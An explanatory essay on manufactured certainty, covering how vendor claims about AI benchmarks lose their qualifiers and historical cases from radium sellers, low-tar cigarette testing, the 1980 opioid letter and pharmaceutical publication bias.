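# Manufactured certainty and vendor claims in the evidence on AI

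## What is manufactured certainty?

Manufactured certainty is having more confidence in a claim than the evidence supports because a party with a stake in the claim influenced how people produced, selected or repeated that evidence. In artificial intelligence (AI), that party is usually a vendor, a company that builds or sells a product. This can happen without anyone lying.

A vendor reports that its model reached the right decision on 90 percent of the sample insurance claims in the company's own test, given five attempts at each. A trade magazine leaves out the five attempts. A consultancy, working from the magazine, leaves out that the company ran the test. A policy paper for ministers cites the consultancy but drops the word "sample", and states that the model decides 90 percent of insurance claims correctly. The figure hasn't changed, but if one success in five independent attempts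 was enough to count, the model's success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 37 percent, which a minister reading the policy paper would have no reason to suspect. A model with that success rate would fail five times in a row on only about 10 percent of claims.

### The study of ignorance

The idea draws on agnotology, the study of how ignorance arises and persists. Robert Proctor, a historian of science, coined the word and set out a program for the field in the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008). He complained that philosophers had built a discipline around how people know things but had barely asked why they don't. He proposed three kinds of ignorance and admitted that the division was somewhat arbitrary.

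Ignorance as a native state is the everyday notion of something not yet known, such as how life began. Scientists like this kind because it gives them problems to work on and, as Proctor notes, to seek grants for. Ignorance as selective choice arises because nobody can study everything. European colonizers brought home the potato and quinine but not the plants that could prevent or end a pregnancy, and Proctor thought it quite possible that no one ever decided to suppress that knowledge. People create and maintain ignorance as a deliberate product through trade secrets, military classification or, in one of Proctor's favorite examples, the tobacco industry's campaign to keep the dangers of smoking looking unproven.

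Research since then has concentrated on the deliberate kind, an imbalance that Kourany and Carrier (2020) set out to correct in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*. For vendor claims, selective choice probably deserves more attention than it has had. A company that tests its model only on the tasks its customers will pay for leaves a gap in public knowledge without planning to.

The deliberate cases do explain part of the mechanism. In *To Know or Better Not to*, Fernández Pinto identifies five tobacco strategies: stressing uncertainty, funding friendly research, recruiting eminent scientists, repeating the message through many outlets, and attacking unwelcome findings. Each distorts something scientists normally do, such as acknowledging uncertainty or sharing results widely. Because only the purpose differs, the product is hard to recognize from outside. Fernández Pinto doesn't claim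 that all commercial research works this way. She also partly concedes a standing criticism of agnotology, that "ignorance" is too vague a subject for a field. She responds by staying close to particular cases, where one can identify the practice that went wrong.

### The mirror image of manufactured doubt

Nearly all the well-known cases concern manufactured doubt, the tactic of making well-supported findings of harm look unsettled. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a version in AI policy, in which an industry facing regulation gains from obscuring the evidence and then calling for more of it before anyone acts.

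 The tactic works by delay: as long as the question looks open, nobody regulates.

Agnotologists noticed the reverse tactic but wrote less about it. Proctor remarks in passing that the tobacco industry sometimes aimed to produce "false knowledge" as well as ignorance. The philosopher Martin Carrier went further in *Agnotological Challenges* (2017), where he put "maintaining unjustified agreement" beside mock controversies. In his chapter for Kourany and Carrier, he treats fabricating dissent and "manufacturing spurious consent" as symmetrical ways to mislead people. His examples of the latter are the painkiller Vioxx, which won general acceptance while data on its side effects stayed hidden, and the flu drug Tamiflu, whose manufacturer grossly overstated its usefulness. Carrier suspects that false harmony may be even more common than false controversy. He offers no count, but the guess is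 reasonable, since a fake consensus, unlike a fake controversy, gives nobody a reason to investigate.

One company can use both tactics at once. An article on manufactured uncertainty in Scientific American describes drug firms that publicize their own reassuring trials while ignoring or hiding worse ones, which weakens the case for harm and strengthens the case for safety. *Manufacturing doubt* (2022) reports experimental evidence on the effect of industry-sponsored messages about fossil fuels, smoking, alcohol and sugary drinks. People who saw these messages had 1.6 times the odds of being unsure or wrongly sure about the risks, compared with people who saw independent ones. The ratio was 2.24 among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject and 1.28 among the most knowledgeable. Because the study pools uncertainty with false certainty, it can't show how much of each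 the messages produced.

"Manufactured certainty" is not yet a settled scholarly term, but Carrier's "spurious consent" and some recent work on AI come close to the idea. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) analyzed 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen were enthusiastic about AI, ten predicted catastrophe, and the rest were mixed or critical of both camps. The researchers examined the texts' assumptions about human and machine intelligence, agency, markets and time. On time, they found "narratives of certainty" where the science was uncertain, such as confident forecasts that human-level AI was two to five years away. Both enthusiasts and catastrophists treated a single future as settled, and the researchers' main worry is that this leaves citizens to decide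 only how fast to react.

The study is useful for its account of how confident language closes off debate. It is a weaker guide to AI itself, because much of its technical case against the forecasts rests on tests of GPT-4, and those results no longer reflect what current models can do. It also deals with opinion pieces and interviews, which usually name the person making the claim. A test result repeated through several documents raises a different problem, because readers can lose track of who produced it.

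### Three conditions

A case of manufactured certainty meets three conditions, as the insurance figure does. First, the claim comes from a source with an interest in people believing it. Second, somebody states it or relies on it with more confidence than the evidence supports. Third, the claim has lost its qualifiers or its provenance (the record of who produced it, how, and with what stake) between its first publication and the text in question.

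Manufactured certainty does not require intent to deceive. Because intentions are hard to establish, Carrier proposes comparing what a study could detect with what people conclude from it. He applies this to bisphenol A, a substance in many plastics that chemically resembles estrogen and might therefore disturb human hormones. Industry researchers tested it on rats that reportedly respond little to estrogen. Such a test helps prevent a harmless substance from being banned by mistake, but it is a poor way to find out whether the substance is harmless, which is the question it was presented as answering. Carrier calls this mismatch "false advertising".

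Opponents of industry can fail the same test. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported more cancer in rats that ate genetically modified maize, but they had designed their study to measure toxicity. A standard cancer study would have needed groups five times as large and a strain of rat less prone to tumors, so their design could not support the conclusion about cancer, which drew the most attention.

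Some people doubt that outsiders can make these judgments reliably. In *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, de Melo-Martín (2023) examines why such practices are hard to impede, starting with the difficulty of identifying them. In earlier work with Kristen Intemann, which Carrier discusses, she warned that attempts to suppress bad dissent could easily silence good dissent too. That worry applies less to manufactured certainty, because the remedy is to restore the missing qualifiers, which doesn't require silencing anyone. Identification is still a problem, because an outsider can compare a claim with the test that the vendor published, but not with the tests it didn't publish.

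### Fraud, hype, error and sound claims

Unlike fraud, which involves false evidence, manufactured certainty can come from true results. Andrew Wakefield's study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism was fraudulent. He manipulated his data, and a third of the children he reported as autistic had no such diagnosis, so adding context could not have made the finding valid. Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* describes how a sugar-industry foundation in the 1960s influenced scientific opinion without committing fraud, by paying Harvard doctors to write a literature review.

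Hype is exaggeration that readers can still trace to the seller. Several companies that sell AI tools to lawyers advertised them as free of "hallucinations", the invented facts and citations that language models sometimes produce. Damien Charlotin reviewed the advertising in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. According to beSpacific's 2026 summary, most of the vendors had overclaimed and later backed away from their claims, at least implicitly. A lawyer who reads such a claim on the company's website knows who is making it and can discount it. The claim would become manufactured certainty if a court's guidance repeated it as a plain fact about the software.

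Honest error can produce just as much misplaced confidence. During the swine flu epidemic of 2009 and 2010, European authorities approved two vaccines after reduced testing because they feared a severe outbreak. The epidemic turned out to be mild, and the vaccines may have raised the incidence of narcolepsy. Carrier does not count this as agnotological, because the authorities were trying to protect the public and the tests, though less sensitive than usual, still addressed the questions of safety and efficacy they were meant to answer. Good faith alone would not exempt a vendor. A company can sincerely believe an inflated reading of its own results, and if others repeat that reading without naming its source, all three conditions hold.

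A vendor's claim can also be well supported. If a company publishes a formal proof that its software has a certain property, along with the proof's assumptions, and anyone can check the proof, then confidence in the claim is warranted. This is true even though the company still has an interest in the claim being believed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) states, as a general standard, that confidence in a claim should be proportional to the available evidence. It deals mainly with claims that nobody is likely to prove with absolute certainty but that evidence can show to be likely or unlikely. Reasonable people will disagree about how much confidence in such claims is too much.

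### The vocabulary of AI testing

Many of the missing qualifiers are technical terms from AI evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) contains a typical one, a test of Korean manufacturing knowledge with 836 multiple-choice questions. Each question has six substantive answers and a seventh option to decline, which matters because only 670 of the questions can be answered from the information given. To see whether the model accepts an error, one version of the test has a user insist on a wrong answer, and another puts the error in a reference document.

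The harness is the setup used to test a model, including the software, the prompts, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets. The five attempts in the insurance example were part of the harness. Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if the harnesses differ.

In a first-party evaluation, the vendor runs the test or reports the result for its own model. The A.X K2 test is first-party, and the developer also wrote the benchmark. In a third-party evaluation, someone other than the vendor runs the test and reports the result. Vendors often publish their results in a system card, a document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that appears around the time of release. Other vendor results appear in a preprint, a research paper that its authors make public before peer review. A preprint can look just like a journal article, and a reader who sees only the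 citation may not realize that the authors were testing their employer's product.

Critics disagree about how much of the problem lies in the benchmarks themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many established benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to measure, and that many of the most visible ones do little except mislead the public and shut outsiders out of the discussion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* puts more of the blame on interpretation. It advises policymakers to ask what a vendor is claiming, what the vendor tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. The second view seems more accurate for a test like the Korean one, which its developer built to assess readiness for deployment in manufacturing. A high score would be good evidence that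 a model can answer textbook-level questions and resist a misleading hint, but much weaker evidence that a factory could use it.

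## How did radium and tobacco companies turn their own claims into accepted facts?

The people who sold radium were right about part of what they claimed. Marie and Pierre Curie identified the element in 1898, and physicians soon found that its radiation could destroy some tumors. Sellers then used radium's reputation from cancer clinics to promote it in hair tonic, soap, drinking water and fertilizer, though they had far weaker evidence for those uses. Tobacco companies later did something similar with a government test of cigarette smoke.

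### A company that educated its own customers

Joseph Flannery, a Pittsburgh industrialist, founded the Standard Chemical Company with his brother James in 1911, after he tried to get radium to treat their sister's cancer and found that only Europe produced it. By 1913 the company was making radium but had few American customers. *Radium City* (Lubenau and Landa, 2019) reports that only three physicians in the country were using radium as a treatment when the company began. So Standard Chemical set out to create a market. It employed physicians and pharmacists to do medical research and campaigned vigorously to inform American doctors about radium.

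*The Radium Industry in the United States* (2022), a chapter by the historian Maria Rentetzi published by the University of Pittsburgh Press, gives a less admiring account of the same company. The company had fifteen chemists in its Pittsburgh laboratory, and in 1913 it produced two short documentary films to promote its operations. Rentetzi concludes that commercial interests determined how the company presented scientific facts, and that people contested medical findings or accepted them depending on how the findings fitted the company's plans. Her earlier article, *The U.S. radium industry* (2008), describes the resulting knowledge as "ready-made in the factory" and entangled with orders and advertising.

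The company's sales subsidiary also published a monthly journal called *Radium* from 1913 to 1925 and supported the founding of the American Radium Society, as the physician Roger Robison records in his history of the subsidiary. A doctor who wanted to learn about the new treatment in 1915 could turn to a specialist journal published by a company that sold radium. Even if the journal's articles were accurate, the company had a say in which questions it covered and had no commercial reason to dwell on the ones that might hurt sales.

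University scientists also gave the company credibility, sometimes more than they intended. In 1911 Standard Chemical paid Bertram Boltwood, a professor of radiochemistry at Yale, $2,500 a year to advise on extracting radium from ore. He was enthusiastic about the work, but the company pressed him for commercially sensitive information about his European colleagues' research and used his name to promote its products, including a radium fertilizer. Boltwood broke off the arrangement at the end of the year.

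Much of what Standard Chemical taught doctors held up. Lubenau and Landa count 3,600 radium therapists in the United States by mid-century and credit the company with starting that growth. But the company also used the cancer results to promote radium for other uses. In 1915 Flannery announced that "it is now conceded" that radium had a definite place in therapy, and added that it was finding considerable use in internal medicine. He didn't say who had conceded this, and his own company had spent the previous two years trying to win that concession.

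In *Maria Rentetzi, Seduced by Radium*, a review of the book that contains the 2022 chapter, Bud (2024) accepts that Standard Chemical branded radium as an unproblematic "scientific" answer to all sorts of health and cosmetic problems. But Bud complains that the book neglects comparable products of the period, such as vitamins. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether the company was exceptional or was doing what health companies did at the time.

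### Testimony in Congress

Standard Chemical's version of events entered the official record in early 1914, when Congress considered reserving public land that contained radium ore. The company held claims on such land, and it sent Flannery to the House hearing along with its research director, medical director and lawyer. The printed record of the hearing runs to 271 pages, and the company's testimony fills 141 of them.

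Flannery also used the Senate hearing to advertise. He told senators that ore residue mixed into fertilizer had raised yields by 65 percent for wheat and 250 percent for corn. The University of Illinois had begun field experiments with radium fertilizer only the previous spring. A reader would have found this salesman's figures in a respectable source, a volume from the Government Printing Office.

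A large share of the record didn't guarantee belief. Representative James Byrnes questioned Flannery harshly, citing the troubles of another Flannery business, which sold medicines containing the metal vanadium. No federal program approved drugs at the time, but the American Medical Association (AMA) reviewed products and listed the ones it accepted. During the hearings, it refused to list the vanadium medicines because the company had supplied no clinical evidence that they worked. The AMA could not ban products, but its demand for evidence damaged Flannery's testimony more than any rival witness did.

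Supporters of federal control also had interests at stake. Howard Kelly, a Johns Hopkins surgeon and a leading advocate, had a related agreement with the Bureau of Mines that gave his private clinic a share of the first seven grams of radium. The bureau later put its production cost at about $37,600 a gram, against a market price of $120,000, which made Standard Chemical look like a profiteer. The company objected that the government project had used richer ore and left out the wages of federal staff. Lubenau and Landa agree that the official figure was misleadingly low. Congress passed none of the bills, as the company had wanted.

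### Genuine radium, carefully measured

Companies that sold radium directly to the public had to persuade people who couldn't see, smell or taste it. *Selling “Healthy” Radium Products With Science* (Eriksson and O'Hagan, 2021) examined 124 Swedish advertisements from 1910 to 1940 for the country's three biggest radium brands. The brands were Miradium, a salt to dissolve in water and drink; Radiophor, a hair tonic; and Schéels, which made soap, creams and medicinal patches.

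Radium advertisers changed their sales pitch as public worries changed. In the 1910s they presented radium as natural and rather mysterious. Some made their notices look like news articles and placed them among the real ones. One used the heading "Nyhet", which in Swedish can mean either a news item or a novelty.

In the 1920s people began to ask whether radium products contained any radium. Many manufacturers had only exposed their goods to radon, a radioactive gas that loses half its strength every 3.8 days, so most of the radioactivity was gone by the time a customer opened the package. Radium takes about 1,600 years to lose half its strength. Miradium's makers responded with the slogan "Contains genuine radium." The claim may well have been true, and it answered buyers' doubts, but a product with real radium would have done much more harm to the people who drank it than a fake.

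When fears about safety grew later in the decade, the advertisers turned to measurement. Schéels gave the radium content of a compress as 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, a precise figure, though few buyers knew what a safe amount would be. Radiophor's makers guaranteed that their tonic was harmless. The companies also cited outside authorities, some vague, such as "a prominent Swedish doctor," and some specific, such as the Curie laboratory in Paris, which according to the advertisements had measured Miradium. Customers had few ways to check these claims. Eriksson and O'Hagan study the advertisements, not their readers, so their work is better evidence of how companies borrowed scientific authority than of how many Swedes were convinced.

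The American drink Radithor was harmful even though its radium content was measured accurately. According to USTUR, a registry that studies people with radioactive material in their bodies, Radithor came with a certification that it contained one microcurie (37,000 atomic decays a second) of each of two forms of radium. The certification covered the drink's contents, not its safety. Eben Byers, a wealthy American socialite, drank several doses a day for about two years to treat an injured arm. His jaw and other bones disintegrated, and he died in 1932. His death led to calls for bans in Britain and the United States and to an official inquiry in Sweden, after which most of the Swedish brands gradually disappeared.

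### The Drinker report

The U.S. Radium Corporation, a separate company in Orange, New Jersey, used radium in luminous paint for watch dials. More than 800 women painted dials there between 1917 and 1923. Their instructors told them to bring their brushes to a point with their lips, so they swallowed a little paint each time. By the early 1920s some of them had anemia, tumors and decaying jaws.

The company's president, Arthur Roeder, asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate. Drinker visited the factory with his wife, Katherine Drinker, and William Castle, both Harvard colleagues. They found dust containing radium throughout the workroom, and the painters' hair, skin and underclothes glowed in the dark. Nearly everyone they examined had abnormal blood. In June 1924 Cecil Drinker sent Roeder a report concluding that working conditions had almost certainly caused the illnesses and recommending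 ways to protect the staff.

Roeder didn't accept this. DeVille and Steiner (1997), in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers and the Dynamics of Occupational Disease*, trace his replies through letters that became part of a sworn deposition. He objected that other plants had no such problem and that the evidence was circumstantial. Later he said that pending lawsuits made it necessary to delay publication. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013), he also cited an internal company report that contradicted Drinker's findings, but refused to let Drinker see it. The company's lawyer eventually explained that the company hadn't expected the Drinkers to falsify anything, but had expected them to keep quiet if their findings were damaging.

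While the report remained private, company officials told injured workers, consumer groups and government investigators that Drinker had cleared the plant. The New Jersey Department of Labor had a version. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on workers' health, learned about it through the National Consumers League, which was helping the painters. *The radium girls and the press* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996) reproduces her April 1925 letter to Katherine Drinker. Hamilton wrote that in the department's copy, "every girl is in perfect condition." She asked whether Roeder could have issued a forged report in the Drinkers' name.

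Harvard School of Public Health states that the company altered the findings before submitting them, while DeVille and Steiner describe company officials misrepresenting what the report concluded. The difference affects how one judges Roeder, since altering the findings would be fraud by the standard applied to Wakefield's vaccine study. Either way, state officials in the department had a document or a description that gave the company's own view the authority of a Harvard investigation, and they had no particular reason to check with Harvard.

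Once the Drinkers understood why Roeder had been stalling, they sent the department their original report and published their findings in August 1925, despite the threat of a lawsuit. The labor commissioner ordered the company to carry out all the safety recommendations, and the factory closed. The false version had lasted about a year, and it was exposed because Hamilton happened to know both the people who wrote the report and those asking the state about it.

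### The company's next expert

By then U.S. Radium had hired Frederick Flinn, an assistant professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University, as a consultant. Flinn had a doctorate but no medical degree. He sought out former dial painters, offered to examine them and told them their work had not harmed them. He told one painter, Grace Fryer, whose teeth were falling out, that her health was as good as his. A colleague who was present agreed emphatically, and Fryer later learned that this colleague was a vice president of U.S. Radium.

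In a December 1926 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Flinn concluded that dial painting posed no industrial hazard and attributed the women's symptoms to syphilis, bacterial infections and other causes. Earlier that year, according to DeVille and Steiner, he had admitted to the Drinkers that radioactive material was involved. A physician who looked up the subject in 1927 would have found contradictory articles by university scientists. The contradiction was manufactured doubt, but a doctor who read only Flinn's article could have taken his confident finding of safety as settled.

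His measurements were also unreliable. He tested the women for radioactivity with an electrometer, an instrument that detects radiation, but reportedly either held it two or three feet from the patient, where the radiation was weaker, or kept a table between them. Joseph Knef, a New York dentist, had already done a better test in 1924 on the jawbone of Amelia Maggia, a painter who had died two years earlier. He wrapped the bone in unexposed dental film for a week, then developed the film.

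Roeder persuaded some careful people by pointing out that about fifty other plants did similar work without any reports of illness. As late as 1927, Raymond Berry, the lawyer for Fryer and four other women, admitted that this seemed to count against his clients. But the Orange plant's paint contained a high proportion of mesothorium, a form of radium that gives off more radiation in the first years after someone swallows it, so the painters there fell ill sooner. They also pointed their brushes more often. And U.S. Radium had quietly settled claims from women at other plants, which was partly why no cases elsewhere were known.

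The delay also had legal consequences. New Jersey gave an injured worker two years to sue, and many of the women took longer to find out what was wrong with them. Berry's five clients, all dying, settled in June 1928 for $50,000, a yearly stipend and their medical expenses. Fewer than a dozen of the more than 800 painters ever received anything. The company's misinformation made the disease harder to diagnose, but diagnosis was already difficult because the symptoms varied widely and doctors were seeing the disease for the first time.

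### Cigarettes that passed the test

The tobacco industry is better known for manufacturing doubt than certainty. In January 1954, soon after researchers had produced tumors in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin, the major American companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They stressed that scientists disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and promised to pay for research. They also said they believed cigarettes were not injurious to health, an oddly confident claim given their insistence that nobody knew the answer.

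Low-tar cigarettes are the tobacco industry's clearest case of manufactured certainty. Tar is the sticky residue of smoke particles, and by the 1960s many scientists reasonably thought that less tar would mean less cancer. Public health officials believed this in good faith. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, told cigarette companies that they could advertise tar and nicotine figures that came from a standard test. The FTC began running the test in its own laboratory in 1967.

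In the FTC's cigarette test, a machine drew a 35-milliliter puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Chemists at the American Tobacco Company had published that puffing pattern in 1936. The test was a way to compare brands under identical conditions. The FTC said at the outset that the test's purpose was not to determine how much any human smoker inhaled, but this important qualifier did not appear on the billboards.

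Manufacturers redesigned the cigarette in ways that lowered the machine's tar readings. The most important change was a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine held the cigarette without covering the holes, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. Some designs also burned faster, so the machine took fewer puffs before it stopped. The average tar reading, weighted by sales, fell from about 38 milligrams per cigarette in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the 1990s.

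People smoke largely to get nicotine, so they compensated for the weaker smoke by taking bigger or more frequent puffs. If half of what the machine draws through a ventilated filter is fresh air, its 35-milliliter puff contains 17.5 milliliters of smoke. A smoker who takes a 50-milliliter puff with the filter's holes covered gets 50 milliliters of smoke, nearly three times as much, but the cigarette's official figure stays the same.

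The companies knew about compensation. In a 1975 study, Philip Morris researchers found that regular Marlboro smokers took larger puffs of Marlboro Lights and so took in no less smoke. The following year, a lawyer at another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that most smokers of filter cigarettes were getting at least as much nicotine and tar as they would from regular ones. The public saw neither document for many years. Meanwhile, the companies sold cigarettes as "light" or "low tar" to people worried about their health, some of whom might otherwise have quit.

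Outsiders found the problem without the internal documents. *Smokers of Low-Yield Cigarettes Do Not Consume Less Nicotine*, published in 1983 by Neal Benowitz and colleagues, reported blood tests of 272 smokers. It found that their levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, bore no relation to the nicotine figures for the brands they smoked. The same year, after complaints from rival manufacturers, the FTC decided that its test understated the tar in Barclay, a Brown & Williamson brand officially rated at one milligram. Barclay's filter had air channels that smokers crushed with their lips but the testing machine left open. The FTC treated Barclay as a special case and kept the test.

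The National Cancer Institute did not publish a full review, Monograph 13, until 2001. It concluded that five decades of changes in cigarette design had produced no evident benefit to public health, and that the official figures gave smokers no meaningful information about how much tar and nicotine they would receive. *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris et al., 2004) compared lung cancer deaths among nearly a million Americans. People who smoked high-tar cigarettes without filters had a greater risk than other smokers, so the machine measurements did reflect a real difference in risk at the top of the range. Risk did not differ between smokers of medium-tar, low-tar and very-low-tar brands, the range in which the companies had been competing for decades.

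In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had marketed low-tar cigarettes deceptively while knowing that they offered no clear health benefit. The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008. It acknowledged that the machine figures were poor indicators of what smokers took in, and it warned companies not to suggest that it endorsed them. Philip Morris had already been arguing in court that the FTC's long acceptance of the figures helped shield the company from fraud claims over the word "light." The Supreme Court rejected that argument a few weeks after the withdrawal.

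### How the claims lasted

The radium and tobacco companies controlled data that outsiders needed. U.S. Radium had commissioned the Drinkers' study and tried to keep it private, and Philip Morris had measured how people really smoked. Both companies publicly contradicted what their own researchers had told them. Standard Chemical is a milder example, since it did publish, but in a journal it owned.

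Individuals could withdraw the authority a company had borrowed from them more easily than a government agency could. Boltwood could resign, and the Drinkers could publish. No single official had lent the FTC's name to the cigarette companies, and withdrawing it meant reversing a policy the agency had defended for four decades. The FTC had also come to depend on the industry for testing, because it closed its own laboratory in 1987 and left the work to one that the tobacco companies ran.

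An official test is especially useful to a seller because the result can be accurate. The figures for a light cigarette were correct for the machine that measured them, much as Radithor's certification could be correct about its radium. Once a number affects sales, a manufacturer has a reason to improve it in the easiest way available, and AI developers have the same incentive with benchmarks. The low-tar case also broadens the idea of an interested source, because the figures came from the government but the companies influenced them through the design of the cigarettes.

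Independent measurement settled the dispute over the dial painters fairly quickly, but not the one over low-tar cigarettes. Benowitz and colleagues showed in 1983 that the nicotine figures didn't predict how much nicotine smokers absorbed, yet the FTC's guidance stayed in force for another 25 years. Scientific caution explains part of the delay, since lung cancer takes decades to develop and a blood test for nicotine can't show who will get it. But the FTC didn't need cancer statistics to know that its machine smoked differently from people, a difference it had acknowledged in 1967.

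## How did drug companies' claims spread through the medical literature?

The billboards gave the FTC's tar figures without their most important qualifier. In the medical literature, one author after another likewise left out the qualifiers in a letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in January 1980, and cited it as proof that opioids rarely cause addiction.

### A letter about hospital patients

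Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, wrote the five-sentence letter after reviewing files on 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, only one of which they considered major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history, even though hospitals used narcotics widely. The only other information in the letter was the names of the drugs.

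Four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000. But Porter and Jick didn't say what doses patients received, how long they took the drugs, how anyone looked for addiction, or whether anyone checked on them after they went home. A patient who received a single dose counted the same as one who took pills for weeks. According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, the patients had only brief hospital stays. The letter provided some evidence about short-term, supervised use, but almost none about taking opioids at home for years for back pain or arthritis.

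In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung, Macdonald and colleagues examined how other authors had cited the letter. They found 608 citations up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each one portrayed the letter's conclusions. Of the citing articles, 439 (72.2 percent) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 percent) didn't mention that the letter's patients were in the hospital. Eleven other stand-alone letters published in the same months had a median of 11 citations.

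Porter and Jick weren't selling anything, but Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, later promoted the idea that pain protects patients from opioid misuse. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* traces that claim to two studies that seemed to put the risk of addiction below 1 percent. One was the 1980 letter, and the other found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients. Citations of the letter rose considerably after OxyContin went on sale in 1995. Some authors went well beyond what Porter and Jick had written, including one, quoted by CBS News, who described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction."

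Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' worries. That is plausible, but a citation count only shows what doctors could have read and can't establish why they wrote prescriptions. The manufacturer was also falsely reassuring doctors. In 2007, it and three executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The count also doesn't separate authors with ties to opioid makers from careless ones. In an editorial for the BMJ, Becker, of Yale's medical school, put some of the blame for the crisis on faulty reasoning and cognitive bias. By 2017, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* added a warning note to the letter, far fewer authors were citing it approvingly.

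### Trials that doctors never read about

Anyone who looked up Porter and Jick's letter could quickly have found the missing qualifiers, but doctors can't look up an unpublished trial. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, credits Robert Rosenthal with naming the "file drawer problem" in 1979, after the place where researchers leave their negative results. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals would be filled with the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95 percent would remain unpublished.

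Rosenthal later helped to measure the problem for antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). The researchers obtained the Food and Drug Administration's own reviews of trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for a published article to match each trial. Companies submit trials to the FDA when they seek approval to sell a drug in the United States, but those trials may never appear in a journal. American Medical News (2008) reported that 94 percent of the trials appeared to be positive in print, but only 51 percent were positive by the FDA's analysis.

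Missing trials explain only part of that gap. According to *Publication Bias in Reporting Drug Efficacy* (2008), a blog post on the study, 31 percent of the trials were unpublished, so 69 of every 100 reached a journal. Even if those 69 included all 51 that the FDA judged positive, only 74 percent of the published trials would have been positive by the FDA's standard. For 94 percent to appear positive, journals must also have published some trials as successes that the FDA had judged to be failures or unclear. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that nearly every trial had worked.

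This is selective reporting, which means publishing only some results, so that the published set misleads even if each result is true. Some of the published antidepressant articles also did something worse by presenting their results more favorably than the FDA did. Turner and colleagues weren't trying to establish who was at fault, and their comparison can't show whether a company withheld a given trial or a journal rejected it. Trial registration, which puts a trial on a public list before it starts, at least lets outsiders see that a result is missing.

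In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published a review of how funding relates to results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first figure and low for the second. For harms the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether the two groups differed.

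The usual signs of a bad study didn't account for the difference. Industry studies were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly and keeping track of them, and they more often reported adequate blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment). A company might also get better results innocently, by dropping unpromising drugs before it pays for a large trial, but that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83). *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* lists choices that can bias a trial before it begins, including the dose, the length of the trial and the treatment the new drug is compared with. Merck made most of these choices at some point while testing Vioxx.

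### Who managed the article

Some companies also controlled how the articles were produced. Sismondo (2007), in *Ghost Management*, uses the term for cases where drug companies and their agents control several steps in the research, analysis, writing and publication of an article, while academics appear as its authors. The companies can also have the article ghostwritten, but Sismondo thinks the study design, the statistics or the choice of journal may matter just as much. The first author of an article on a Merck trial of Vioxx told The New York Times that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft and sent it to him for editing. The published article omitted some of the deaths in the trial.

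Sismondo's best evidence is a document that came out through a lawsuit. It lists 85 manuscripts on the antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft) that the communications firm Current Medical Directions was coordinating for Pfizer. The firm tracked drafts, submission dates and journals' requests for revisions. For some manuscripts, it had not yet decided on authors and entered "TBD" instead.

Most of the 85 manuscripts appeared in medical journals between 1998 and 2000 under the names of academic researchers. Sismondo searched a medical database for those years and found 479 articles with sertraline as a keyword, 211 of which had it in the title. This implies that the firm had managed between 18 and 40 percent of the literature on the drug. These percentages are rough because some of the 85 came out in other years or not at all. They also cover one drug during a period of heavy marketing, and Sismondo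 acknowledges that half the upper figure might be more typical.

The managed articles had influence out of proportion to their number. David Healy and Dinah Cattell, who analyzed the list, found that these articles appeared in more prominent journals than other articles on sertraline and were cited 20.2 times each on average, compared with 7.7 for the others. Healy and Cattell described them as uniformly positive about the drug and found that they underreported side effects. An independent expert reviewing the evidence on sertraline would have started with the published articles, and the most cited of those would often have been Pfizer's.

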